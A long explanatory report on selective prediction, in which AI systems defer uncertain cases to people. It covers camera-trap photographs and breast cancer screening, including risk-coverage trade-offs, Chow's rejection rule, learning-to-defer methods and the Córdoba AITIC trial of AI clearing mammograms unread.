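# Deferring uncertain AI predictions to people in conservation and healthcare

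## How a system decides which cases to hand to a person

In selective prediction, an AI system decides some cases and withholds its decision on the rest, which usually go to a person. Researchers have tried it mainly on medical images and wildlife photographs. In breast screening, software scores a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, for the likelihood of cancer. The software can record a normal result without a radiologist if the score is very low, but a radiologist reads the image if the score is doubtful. Wildlife researchers use camera traps, which are unattended cameras triggered by movement or heat. Software can discard photographs that almost certainly show no animal and send a volunteer or an ecologist any that might show one. Most camera-trap photographs are empty. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) report that roughly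 seven in ten are empty in Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label these images.

A system defers a case to a person when it judges its own prediction too unreliable. It compares the prediction's confidence score, which is the model's estimate of how reliable the prediction is, with a threshold, and cases that score below the threshold go to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the AI decides itself, and the deferral rate is the share it hands over. Selective risk is the AI's error rate on the cases it decides. Suppose an AI would get 50 of 1,000 photographs wrong if it decided them all. If it instead defers 200 and gets 16 of the other 800 wrong, its coverage is 80%, its deferral rate is 20%, and its selective risk is 2%, compared with an error rate of 5% if it had deferred none.

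### What deferral is not

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three workflows. Deferral is a form of delegation, which gives each case to either the person or the machine. Most research on people working with AI concerns AI assistance, by far the most popular workflow, in which a person sees the AI's output and still decides every case. The third workflow, combination, merges the two answers by some rule, as astronomers have done with volunteers' and a neural network's classifications of supernova images.

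The difference between deferral and AI assistance matters because they fail in different ways. The known hazard of AI assistance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI's output even when it is wrong. Under deferral, nobody reviews the cases the AI handles, so automation bias cannot affect them, but nobody can catch the AI's errors either. The literature does not use these terms consistently. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, use "selective prediction" for a system that hides its unreliable outputs from clinicians, who still treat every patient themselves. In this report's terms, that is AI assistance with some outputs withheld.

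Some software sorts the queue by urgency instead, moving suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan, so coverage (the share of cases the software decides alone) is zero, but suspicious scans are read sooner.

### Error against coverage

Lowering the confidence threshold lets the AI keep more cases, but it is less sure of the added ones. This raises coverage (the share of cases the AI keeps) and usually also selective risk (its error rate on those cases). The risk-coverage curve plots one against the other and describes a selective system much better than any single accuracy figure.

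Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their network got about 6.5% of the test images wrong when it had to answer every time. With the threshold set for an error rate of at most 5%, it answered for 96% of the images. For 2% it answered for 85%, and for 1% it answered for 79%, with an actual error rate of 0.9%. The scheme is attractive because the fifth of the images withheld at the strictest setting included roughly nine in ten of the network's mistakes.

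Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare the curves of real systems with that of an ideal one, whose confidence scores rank every correct prediction above every wrong one. With such scores, an AI that is 95% accurate overall could keep 95% of cases without error. If it kept more, it would have to accept some of its mistakes, and its accuracy would be 95% divided by the coverage. The AI in the example above falls short of this ideal because 16 of its 50 errors were among the 800 photographs it kept, whereas perfect ranking would have put all 50 among the 200 it deferred. Rabanser and Papernot trace such shortfalls to several causes, including inherently ambiguous cases, models too weak for the task, and scores that rank cases in the wrong order.

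### Chow's rule

The system still needs a rule for choosing a point on the curve. C. K. Chow, who had worked on the problem for character recognition in 1957, gave the classical answer in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The system should withhold its decision when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from withholding. In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970), Hellman and Raviv restated the rule as a threshold. The system withholds its decision if the probability of the most likely answer falls below a cut-off that depends on the relative losses from error and rejection.

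For a yes-or-no question, the rule becomes two cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for withholding an answer. The system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and withholds its answer in between.

The two cut-offs are symmetrical there only because both kinds of error carry the same penalty, which is not the case in cancer screening. In an invented example, a radiologist's reading might carry a penalty of 1, recalling a healthy woman for further tests 10, and missing a cancer 500. If the probability of cancer is p, clearing the image without a reading carries an average penalty of 500p, which is less than 1 only when p is below 0.2%. Recalling the woman without a reading carries an average penalty of 10(1 − p), which is less than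 1 only when p is above 90%. Every image in between goes to the radiologist. Penalties like these protect sensitivity, the share of cancers found, but take up more of radiologists' time and somewhat reduce specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

Hellman and Raviv also derived a limit on the share of cases that a given cut-off can send to people. Each case sent to a person has an error probability of at least one minus the cut-off, so the share cannot exceed the AI's overall error rate divided by one minus the cut-off. For an AI with a 5% error rate, a cut-off of 80% can send at most a quarter of cases to people, and a cut-off of 90% can send at most half.

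These calculations require calibrated probabilities, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

The system also needs values for errors and for human review, but it is often hard to say how many hours of an expert's time a missed leopard or a missed cancer is worth. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two alternatives: fix the highest tolerable selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise the risk. The second suits a service with a set number of reading hours, where, as *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes, the bottleneck is the rate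 at which people can process the withheld cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that these two formulations and the one using explicit values all lead to the same strategy: compute the expected loss from an error on each case, keep the cases below a cut-off, and withhold those above it. The formulations differ only in where they set the cut-off and how they treat cases that fall exactly on it.

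### Thresholds on the model's own confidence

The simplest methods do this using only the AI's own scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure starts with a trained network and works as follows.

1. Collect a fresh set of cases with known answers. For CIFAR-10 this was about 5,000 images.
2. Run the network on each and record a confidence score. The usual score is the largest value in the network's final layer, whose values are positive and sum to one.
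3. Sort the cases by score and try a threshold in the middle. Count the errors among the cases above it, and compute from that count an upper limit on the true error rate.
4. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold to keep more cases; if it is above, raise the threshold. Repeat, halving the range each time. With 5,000 cases this takes 13 rounds.

The output is a threshold and an error limit that holds with a chosen probability, 99.9% in the experiments. This guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, violates that assumption. Rabanser and Papernot found that the curve dropped further below the ideal on cancer-detection images from a hospital system outside the training data. Correct answers can also take a long time to obtain. A normal mammogram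 is not fully confirmed until the next screening is due and no interval cancer has appeared, meaning a cancer diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening is due.

This method uses the scores only to put cases in order, so the final layer's top value need not be a true probability. A correction that turns every score of 0.99 into 0.93 and every 0.95 into 0.88 may bring the scores closer to true probabilities, but the order stays the same, so the AI keeps the same cases at a given coverage. Rabanser and Papernot confirmed this with temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw outputs by a constant. It improved calibration but barely changed the curve. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it does reorder the cases. A network can also be trained from the start to withhold predictions. *SelectiveNet* (2019) describes one that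 learns to predict and to select cases together, for a coverage chosen in advance.

A low score can also mean more than one thing. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity from novelty. A blurred shape that could be a jackal or a fox is ambiguous, while a species absent from the training photographs is novel. The top score is an unreliable way to detect novelty, because the network has to divide its certainty among the species it has labels for and may assign nearly all of it to one of them.

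### When the person can be wrong

Chow's rule assigns the same fixed penalty whenever the system withholds a prediction. That is reasonable if the case goes to a laboratory test that is always right. A radiologist or a volunteer is sometimes wrong, and more often on some cases than on others, so the penalty for deferring a case becomes a penalty for the person's time plus the penalty for an error multiplied by the chance that this person gets this case wrong.

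The effect on the team is a matter of simple arithmetic:

team accuracy = coverage × AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps + deferral rate × people's accuracy on the cases it defers

The AI in the earlier example, which is 95% accurate overall, is right on 98% of the 80% of cases it keeps and would be right on 83% of the 20% it defers. The kept cases contribute 78.4 percentage points to the combined accuracy of the AI and people, regardless of how people do on the rest. If people get 92% of the deferred cases right, the combined accuracy is 96.8%. If they get 85% right, it is 95.4%, a gain that may be too small to justify people's time. If they get 80% right, it is 94.4%, which is worse than letting the AI decide every case.

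Deferring cases to people improves overall accuracy only if they get more than 83% of those cases right, because the AI alone would get 83% right. The improvement over the AI alone equals the deferral rate multiplied by the difference between people's accuracy and the AI's on the deferred cases. If people's time costs money, that difference must be large enough to justify the expense. The AI and people together are more accurate than people alone only if the AI is more accurate than people on the cases it keeps.

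A person's average accuracy is not enough to answer either question. An ecologist might be right 96% of the time, more often than the AI, but score 99.5% on the photographs the AI would keep and only 82% on those it would defer. If the AI deferred to her, the team's accuracy would be 94.8%, lower than either would achieve alone. A colleague who scored 93% on the kept photographs and 92% on the deferred ones would average only 92.8%, but would raise the team's accuracy to 96.8%. The ecologist's pattern is plausible, because an animal half hidden in long grass is hard for both software and people to identify.

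Better ordering also helps here. If all of the AI's errors fell among the deferred cases, its accuracy on them would be 75% instead of 83%. People who got 80% of those cases right would then raise overall accuracy instead of lowering it.

### Learning to defer

A threshold on the AI's confidence uses no information about the person who would take the case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed including that information, an approach they called learning to defer. Their example is a melanoma model that is often wrong about tumours without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They also proved that withholding predictions at a fixed penalty is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example.

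In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that when all errors are equally serious, the best possible rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right about the case as the AI's most likely answer. They prefer training a single network to comparing the outputs of two separately trained models, one that classifies the case and one that predicts whether the person will be right. Each training example includes the case, the true answer and the person's answer. The network has one output for each possible label and an extra output for "defer". Training rewards a high output for the true label on every example, and also rewards a high "defer" output on examples that the person got right. In use, the system takes the largest output and sends the case to the person if that output is "defer". With joint training, a network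 of limited capacity can concentrate on the cases where the person is weak.

The researchers tested the joint method on CIFAR-10 images with a simulated annotator built from the labels of real crowdworkers. The annotator was right 95.2% of the time on average, but 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses, and the method exploits this kind of unevenness. Together, the system and annotator reached 96.3% accuracy with the joint method. Comparing two separately trained models gave 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone. However, the joint method deferred 48% of the images and the comparison method 21%, so the extra accuracy required more than twice the human labour.

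A classifier and a person working together can also do worse than either would alone on a measure the system wasn't trained to improve. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often harmless tweets were flagged in African-American English and in other English. The rates differed by 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the simulated moderator alone, but by 0.45 when the system deferred by comparing confidence estimates.

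Choosing well between a person and the AI could improve results considerably. Bondi and colleagues found that individual volunteers scored 96.1% on the Serengeti images and the AI scored 97.2%, while choosing perfectly between them for each image would have scored 99.4%. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a system that chooses among several people, learning to route each image to whichever annotator suits it.

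No real system assigns every case perfectly, partly for a reason of principle. As Nalisnick and colleagues show, the component that assigns cases must identify where the person is better than the AI, which becomes harder as the person's expertise grows. A component that could predict the person perfectly would make her unnecessary. She is most worth keeping when she has information the software lacks, such as years of acquaintance with the patient. But the software must then decide whether to call on her without that information, so it will sometimes keep a case that she would have got right.

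Handing over the whole case can waste useful information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a task with two yes-or-no features and four possible answers. The machine receives one feature and the person receives the other, so neither can work out the answer alone. Even a perfect rule for choosing between them falls short, because the answer depends on both features and deferral always discards one.

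Learning to defer uses a person's past answers to predict their future ones, but those past answers usually come from people working on their own. They may not predict how accurate people will be on deferred cases. Bondi and colleagues found that people's accuracy on deferred images depended on what they were told about the deferral.

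## The case for letting AI clear the mammograms it is sure of

Few screening mammograms show cancer. Yoel Shoshan, Ran Bakalo and their team, quoted in Physics World's *Study underlines AI’s clinical potential in breast cancer screening*, say that 99.5% of screening exams are cancer-free. European programmes usually use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. At that rate, radiologists make about 400 readings for every woman with cancer.

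Radiologists are also scarce. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a report on the German programme, describes staff shortages and readers who interpret hundreds of images a week. Recent guidelines that extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies will add to the workload. Digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a stack of thin slices from X-rays taken at several angles, will also add to it. It improves cancer detection but takes about twice as long to read as an ordinary mammogram.

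Reading so many normal images may lead radiologists to miss cancers. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) argues that high volumes, together with small and subtle lesions, make misses more likely. If software removed the exams that were almost certainly normal, radiologists could spend longer on the rest.

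This view depends on the AI making mistakes on different cases from radiologists. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier research has found this pattern. An AI that is worse than a radiologist on average can still be better on the exams where its score is extreme, and it would decide only those.

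### Two thresholds and a safety net

Early schemes used AI only to clear normal exams. According to Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulations of such schemes suggested that greatly reducing the number of exams radiologists read might mean missing an unacceptable number of cancers. They therefore added a second threshold for suspicious exams. Their AI gives each exam a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of malignancy. It clears exams below the lower threshold as normal. If an exam scores above the upper threshold, a "safety net" marks it as suspicious, whatever the radiologist concluded. Exams between the two thresholds go to the radiologist, who does not see the AI's assessment.

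The researchers used about 1.2 million exams from eight sites in the German national programme. They trained the network on exams from six sites and set the thresholds on other exams from those sites. At their main setting, about 3% of cancers scored below the lower threshold and about 2% of normal exams scored above the upper one. They tested the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from the two remaining sites, and weighted the results to match the mix of exams in real screening.

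| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams the AI correctly clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| AI, with doubtful exams deferred to the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |

The AI alone was worse than a single radiologist on both measures, but the two together were better than either. The pattern was the same on new exams from the six original sites, where the combination reached 89.7% sensitivity and 93.8% specificity with 60.7% of exams cleared, compared with 85.7% and 93.4% for the radiologist. The combination did better because the AI was better at telling cancers from normal exams among the exams it kept. Over all exams from the two new sites, a randomly chosen cancer had a 95.1% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal exam. Among the exams outside the two thresholds, that chance was 98.2%,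 which was better than the radiologists' result on the same exams.

Leibig and colleagues also tried other settings, which show the effect of each threshold. When the upper threshold stays the same and the lower one moves so that the AI clears 73.8% of exams instead of 44.5%, sensitivity falls from 91.0% to 88.3% and specificity rises from 93.3% to 95.2%. Clearing more exams means missing some cancers that the radiologist would have caught, but also sparing some healthy women whom the radiologist would have flagged. For this radiologist, in a programme with six cancers per 1,000 women, the change would mean about 16 more missed cancers, 1,900 fewer false alarms and 29,000 fewer exams to read per 100,000 exams.

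The upper threshold has the opposite effect. With the lower threshold fixed, loosening the safety net raises sensitivity from 88.4% to 92.1% but lowers specificity from 95.0% to 92.1%. So the extra cancers detected in the table came from the safety net, and the false alarms removed by clearing mammograms offset those the safety net added.

Two features of the test limit what it can show about missed cancers. The data contained only cancers that screening had found, so a sensitivity of 87.2% means one radiologist caught 87.2% of the cancers that two radiologists caught between them. The data included no interval cancers, so we can't tell how the AI would have scored them. The simulation also covered only one reader, before the meeting where German radiologists settle disagreements, so a second reader might have caught some of the cancers the AI cleared.

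The simulation also treated the AI's confident verdicts as final, whereas in practice Leibig and colleagues would have the software fill in a normal report for the radiologist to accept, and issue a warning if the radiologist called an exam normal when its score was above the upper threshold. This keeps a person nominally in charge but brings back automation bias, and if the radiologist opens each exam to check the report, the savings will be smaller than those in the table. Vara, a Berlin company that employed several of the researchers, paid for the study.

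### Learning from past decisions when to defer

Leibig and colleagues chose their thresholds by trying pairs and counting the results. Dvijotham and colleagues, most of them at Google and DeepMind, instead built a system that learns when to defer, called CoDoC (complementarity-driven deferral to clinical workflow). A version of their paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC uses only the diagnostic AI's scores and doesn't change the AI itself, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product that it has no right to alter.

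For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true answer from a later biopsy or laboratory test. An AI with a fixed cut-off gives the same answer for every patient with the same score. If it calls all women who score 0.3 normal, it is right about every healthy woman with that score and wrong about every woman with cancer. The records show how many of the cancers among these same women the clinicians found, and how many of the healthy women they flagged. CoDoC compares the AI's performance with the clinicians' at each score, using a weight that sets how much sensitivity counts against specificity, and defers to the clinicians at the scores where they did better.

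Few screened women have cancer, so there may be only a handful of cancers near any given score. Many pairs of thresholds then fit the past data equally well, and some of them will do badly on new exams. To reduce this problem, CoDoC smooths the counts across neighbouring scores before comparing them. With plenty of past cases, CoDoC and the threshold search that Leibig and colleagues used gave nearly identical results, but the smoothing helped on a small American dataset, where CoDoC had only 26 cancers to learn from.

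The main test of CoDoC used the records of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. Double reading, with a third opinion where needed, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. The figures for the AI alone were 64.9% and 93.9%. When CoDoC let the AI decide some exams and sent the others through double reading, they were 68.3% and 96.9%. These sensitivities are lower than the German ones because the long follow-up included cancers that nobody had seen at screening.

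Dvijotham and colleagues summarise this as 25% fewer false positives with no drop in cancers detected, and 66% less work for clinicians. The workload figure comes from their count of readings per exam, which fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The false-positive figure is harder to reproduce, because a rise in specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% removes about a fifth of false positives, not a quarter. The recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000.

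They make a bolder claim for a scheme that defers to one radiologist instead of two, saying it would be more accurate than double reading with only 15% of a single reader's workload. At that setting, specificity was slightly higher, at 96.5%, but sensitivity was 64.4% against 67.6%. The scheme found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers, which many screening programmes would not regard as an improvement.

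In the small American dataset, CoDoC matched a single radiologist's sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with 53% fewer readings. The half used for testing had only about 30 exams with cancer, so detecting one more or one fewer would have changed the sensitivity by three percentage points.

Deferral did not help every AI system when CoDoC was tested on tuberculosis screening. At three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, 23,954 people had both a chest X-ray and a laboratory test for tuberculosis. The X-rays were meant to identify who needed the more expensive laboratory test. All five commercial AI systems that read the X-rays outperformed the radiologists. CoDoC still cut false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the systems without a significant loss of sensitivity, though a radiologist had to read the X-rays of one in every three or four people. It did not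 improve the results of the two strongest systems.

Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better rule could have made deferral useful for those two products. They allowed up to ten separate bands of scores in which to defer, and let the system learn from the same cases they tested it on, which would normally inflate its results. Even so, it barely beat the AI alone. The radiologists didn't improve on the AI enough at any score to justify asking them, so a centre with one of those two products would do about as well letting it decide every X-ray. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it hires anyone to read deferred cases.

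### What old records leave out

Both studies simulated deferral using decisions that radiologists had made years earlier. The researchers assumed that radiologists would decide the same way under a deferral scheme. But those radiologists had read each doubtful exam among many normal ones, whereas a deferral scheme would give them mostly doubtful exams.

Other replays have produced savings of similar size. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes one in which the AI cleared exams with low scores, sent those with moderate scores to a radiologist and recalled women with suspicious scores. Workload fell by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, with no significant loss of sensitivity. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports on 30,724 tomosynthesis exams from Norway. Using AI to choose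 which exams a radiologist should read could have cut human readings by about 70%, while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

A Dutch team took a more cautious approach. Its AI estimated its own uncertainty separately from the likelihood of cancer, and decided an exam only when that uncertainty was low. Radiologists still had to read 61.9% of exams, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The same article describes a 52-year-old woman with an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. One radiologist had passed her exam as normal and the other had marked it suspicious, but the AI would have been certain enough to clear it. In a statement from the Radiological Society of North America, a member of the team said "We're not there yet", but she thought the uncertainty measure and quality control could get them there.

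Thresholds that work on old records may also fail on new exams. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 current cases at 12 British sites, which did not affect anyone's care. The new exams differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold.

### The Córdoba trial

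Only a study of current patients can settle such doubts, and a screening unit in Córdoba, Spain, has now completed one. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results of this trial, called AITIC (Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs). It covered 31,301 women who attended routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024, of whom 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis.

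The trial was paired, meaning that every woman's exam went through both reading strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the exam without AI. In the AI strategy, a commercial program called Transpara scored it from 1 to 10. The program cleared exams scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and no radiologist looked at them. Two radiologists read exams scoring 8 to 10 with the AI's findings in view. Pairing removes the chance differences between two groups of women, so the trial could detect smaller effects than a comparison of separate groups of the same size.

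OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the fullest counts:

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams with no human reading | 0 | 19,917 |
| Radiologists' readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

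The AI strategy reduced readings by 63.6%. The researchers tested whether it was non-inferior, meaning no more than 5% worse in relative terms, on both detection and recall. The detection rate rose by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), so the AI strategy was superior on that measure. The recall rate rose by 14.8%, and even the lower end of the confidence interval, 9.0%, exceeded the 5% limit, so the strategy did not meet the non-inferiority standard for recall.

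The failure matters because the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, predicted that AI would cut the workload by more than half without worsening either rate. The table's percentages imply that the AI strategy recalled roughly 220 more women and found 30 more cancers. The extra recalls were about as likely to find cancer as ordinary ones, so the share of recalled women who had cancer hardly changed. But most of the extra women recalled had further tests and did not have cancer.

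With ordinary mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, the detection and recall rates stayed roughly level, while readings fell by 65.5%.

### The cancers in the exams nobody read

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of them, the AI strategy alone found 54, and standard reading alone found 24. The AI had cleared the exams of 11 of those 24 women. That is one known cancer for about every 1,800 cleared exams, compared with one for every 47 exams the AI passed to radiologists, so the score heavily concentrated the cancers in the exams that people read. Still, a programme that relied on the AI strategy would have given those 11 women a normal result, and they made up 5.6% of the women whose cancers standard reading found.

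Nine of the 11 known cancers among cleared exams were in the tomosynthesis group. Combining this with the share of exams cleared in each group gives about one known cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams and one per 5,400 cleared mammograms. Eleven cases are too few to estimate the ratio between these rates precisely. Still, the detection rate for tomosynthesis stayed level because gains elsewhere offset the cancers missed through clearing, and a programme that uses tomosynthesis cannot assume the average of one in 1,800.

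*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, offers some reassurance about the 11 missed cancers. Only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer in 91% of them, which suggests that the signs were faint. The company also compares the 11 cancers missed "when using Transpara" with 54 missed without it. That comparison undercounts the AI strategy's misses. The strategy missed 24 cancers that standard reading found, so 24 is the number to compare with 54. In the other 13 cases, two radiologists had read the exam with the AI's help and missed the cancer.

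The count of 11 is also a minimum, since it includes only cancers that standard reading caught. Any cancer in a cleared exam that both strategies missed would not yet have been found.

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal result and the next appointment, would normally expose such misses. Screening programmes judge themselves partly by how many occur, and the obvious test of letting AI clear mammograms unread is whether that number rises. AITIC cannot show whether it would, because each woman went through both strategies and had only one outcome. When standard reading found a cancer that the AI had cleared, doctors diagnosed it, so it could no longer surface later as an interval cancer. The same was true of the 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found. Any interval cancer would follow a normal result from both strategies and count equally against each.

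The trial therefore doesn't show how many of the 11 women would have fallen ill before their next screening, and how many had a slow-growing tumour that the next screening would have caught in time. The same uncertainty applies to the 54, some of which might never have caused harm. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers but 35% more cancers confined to the ducts or lobules, many of which grow slowly or not at all.

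A French trial listed on TrialX has the same limitation by design, because a woman is called back if either way of reading is positive. To compare interval cancers, researchers have to randomly assign each woman to one strategy. Sweden's MASAI trial did this with over 100,000 women, but ecancer reports that a radiologist still read every low-risk exam.

### What clearing did and what AI support did

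In AITIC, radiologists no longer read most exams, and they had an AI assistant for the rest. The combined result was more cancers found with less work, but the two changes have opposite effects on the number of cancers found.

An exam that the AI clears cannot lead to a recall or a detected cancer, so clearing exams can only lower the number of women recalled and the number of cancers found. The increases in detection and recalls must therefore have come entirely from the exams that radiologists read with AI support.

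Clearing exams without a human reading lost 11 cancers. On the exams that people did read, AI-supported radiologists found 54 cancers that standard readers missed and missed 13 that standard readers found, a net gain of 41. Per 1,000 women, that is roughly a gain of 1.3 from supported reading and a loss of 0.35 from clearing, which together give the reported increase of about 1.0. If two radiologists with AI support had read every exam, they might have found up to 239 cancers instead of 228, but with 39,834 more readings. Clearing therefore saved about 3,600 readings for each cancer it lost.

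That division is not exact. Radiologists might also have missed some of the 11 cancers if they had seen the low AI scores, in which case clearing caused fewer misses than it seems. Clearing may also have contributed to the 41, because radiologists may pay closer attention when they read a third as many exams and one in 47 has a cancer. A trial with a third strategy, in which radiologists read every exam with AI support, would have separated these effects.

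The same unit had already tried something close to that third strategy. From March 2021 to March 2022, its radiologists double-read every exam with support from the same version of Transpara and cleared none automatically. Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared 11,998 women screened this way with a matched group of the same size from the year before. Cancer detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 per 1,000, and the recall rate rose from 5.4% to 6.1%. Recalls also rose by 0.7 percentage points in AITIC, which is consistent with AI support causing the increase. The comparison is weaker evidence than a trial because the two groups attended in different years and the earlier year began with the arrival of covid-19.

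In that study, the AI put 7,917 exams in its low-risk category, and only one of the 108 cancers was among them. One in 7,917 is a much lower rate than AITIC's one in 1,800. Chance may explain some of the difference. But the earlier readers could see how the AI had rated each exam, and a low-risk label may have led them to overlook cancers that AITIC's readers, who did not know the AI's scores, would have noticed. If so, the AITIC figure is more trustworthy.

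*AI-based Strategies to Reduce Workload in Breast Cancer Screening* (Raya-Povedano et al., 2021), an earlier simulation using Córdoba's own records, also found fewer recalls. It used 15,987 exams from 2015 and 2016, with 113 cancers, including 15 interval cancers. The simulated scheme cleared the tomosynthesis exams that the AI rated least suspicious and kept the radiologists' original decisions on the others, but also recalled any woman whom the radiologists had cleared and the AI rated very suspicious. Reading time fell by 72.5%, from 568 hours to 156, and recalls fell by 16.7%. The scheme found 95 of the 113 cancers, compared with 92 for double reading.

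In the later trial, recalls rose by almost as much as the simulation had predicted they would fall. The simulation used decisions radiologists had already made, so it could not show how they would react to the AI. In the simulation, clearing exams removed recalls, and only the automatic recall of very suspicious exams added any. When radiologists in the trial could see the AI's marks, they recalled more women. To reduce work without the extra recalls, a programme might let the AI clear low-scoring exams and have radiologists read the rest unaided, but it would then lose the main source of the extra cancer detections.

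The replay also supports the argument that clearing could free up time to read better images. Tomosynthesis exams take longer to read than ordinary mammograms, but tomosynthesis with AI clearing needed 29.7% less reading time than double reading of ordinary mammograms and found 25% more of the cancers. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography, DBT workload for radiologists?* quotes the Córdoba researchers, who cite the "increasing lack of expert breast radiologists" as a reason why programmes may need such strategies.

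The case for clearing mammograms without a radiologist reading them has to rest on the work it saves and on what radiologists do with the time. Supporters also have an ethical reply to people troubled by unread exams. ScreenPoint Medical quotes the trial's researchers as saying that radiologists miss more cancers when they work without AI support. That is true of the trial, but it is a reason to give radiologists the AI's findings, which a programme can do while still having them read every exam.

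In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the trial's researchers say programmes should not switch over until they have arranged automatic checks on image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI after its introduction. Without the image checks, nobody would notice a blurred or badly positioned image in an exam that no radiologist reads. ScreenPoint Medical says its American clearance and European certificate cover Transpara only as an aid to a physician who reads the exam, so clearing exams unread remains experimental.

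### Clearing only the second reading

A less drastic version keeps one radiologist on every exam and uses AI to decide which exams need a second. In France, a second radiologist checks mammograms that the first has called normal or benign. In a 2026 study discussed by Yao and Chae, Tourasse and colleagues applied AI retrospectively to such exams. Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* that the AI scored 76.6% of 55,589 mammograms, from 42,419 women aged 50 to 74, as low risk, so it could have removed about 77% of second readings. Every exam would still get a first reading, so this would cut total readings by less than two-fifths, well below the 63.6% in Córdoba.

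Murphy reports 183 additional recalls, which led to 12 cancer diagnoses, one of them in the low-risk group. She attributes these recalls to the AI, but a recall from the group that the AI considered low risk seems more likely to have come from a human second reader. If so, second readers found 12 cancers that the first readers had missed, and clearing the low-risk exams would have missed one of them.

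Letting the AI clear low-risk exams would have missed one cancer in about 42,600 exams in France and one in 1,800 in Córdoba. The French rate is lower mostly because a radiologist had already picked out the women with visible cancers before the AI scored the exams. The losses are closer as a share of the cancers that the skipped readings would have found, at one in 12 of those added by second reading in France and 11 of the 198 found by double reading in Córdoba.

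## The same division of work in eye, chest, skin and cervical checks

Software was clearing medical tests without a person reading them long before the Córdoba trial. It began reporting some cervical slides as normal in the late 1990s. Scotland's eye screening for people with diabetes has worked this way for more than a decade, and the NHS has conditionally accepted software that can discharge patients with harmless skin lesions. The evidence for chest X-rays still comes from old records. A pilot in Utah is testing the idea on repeat prescriptions.

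### Cervical slides marked "no further review"

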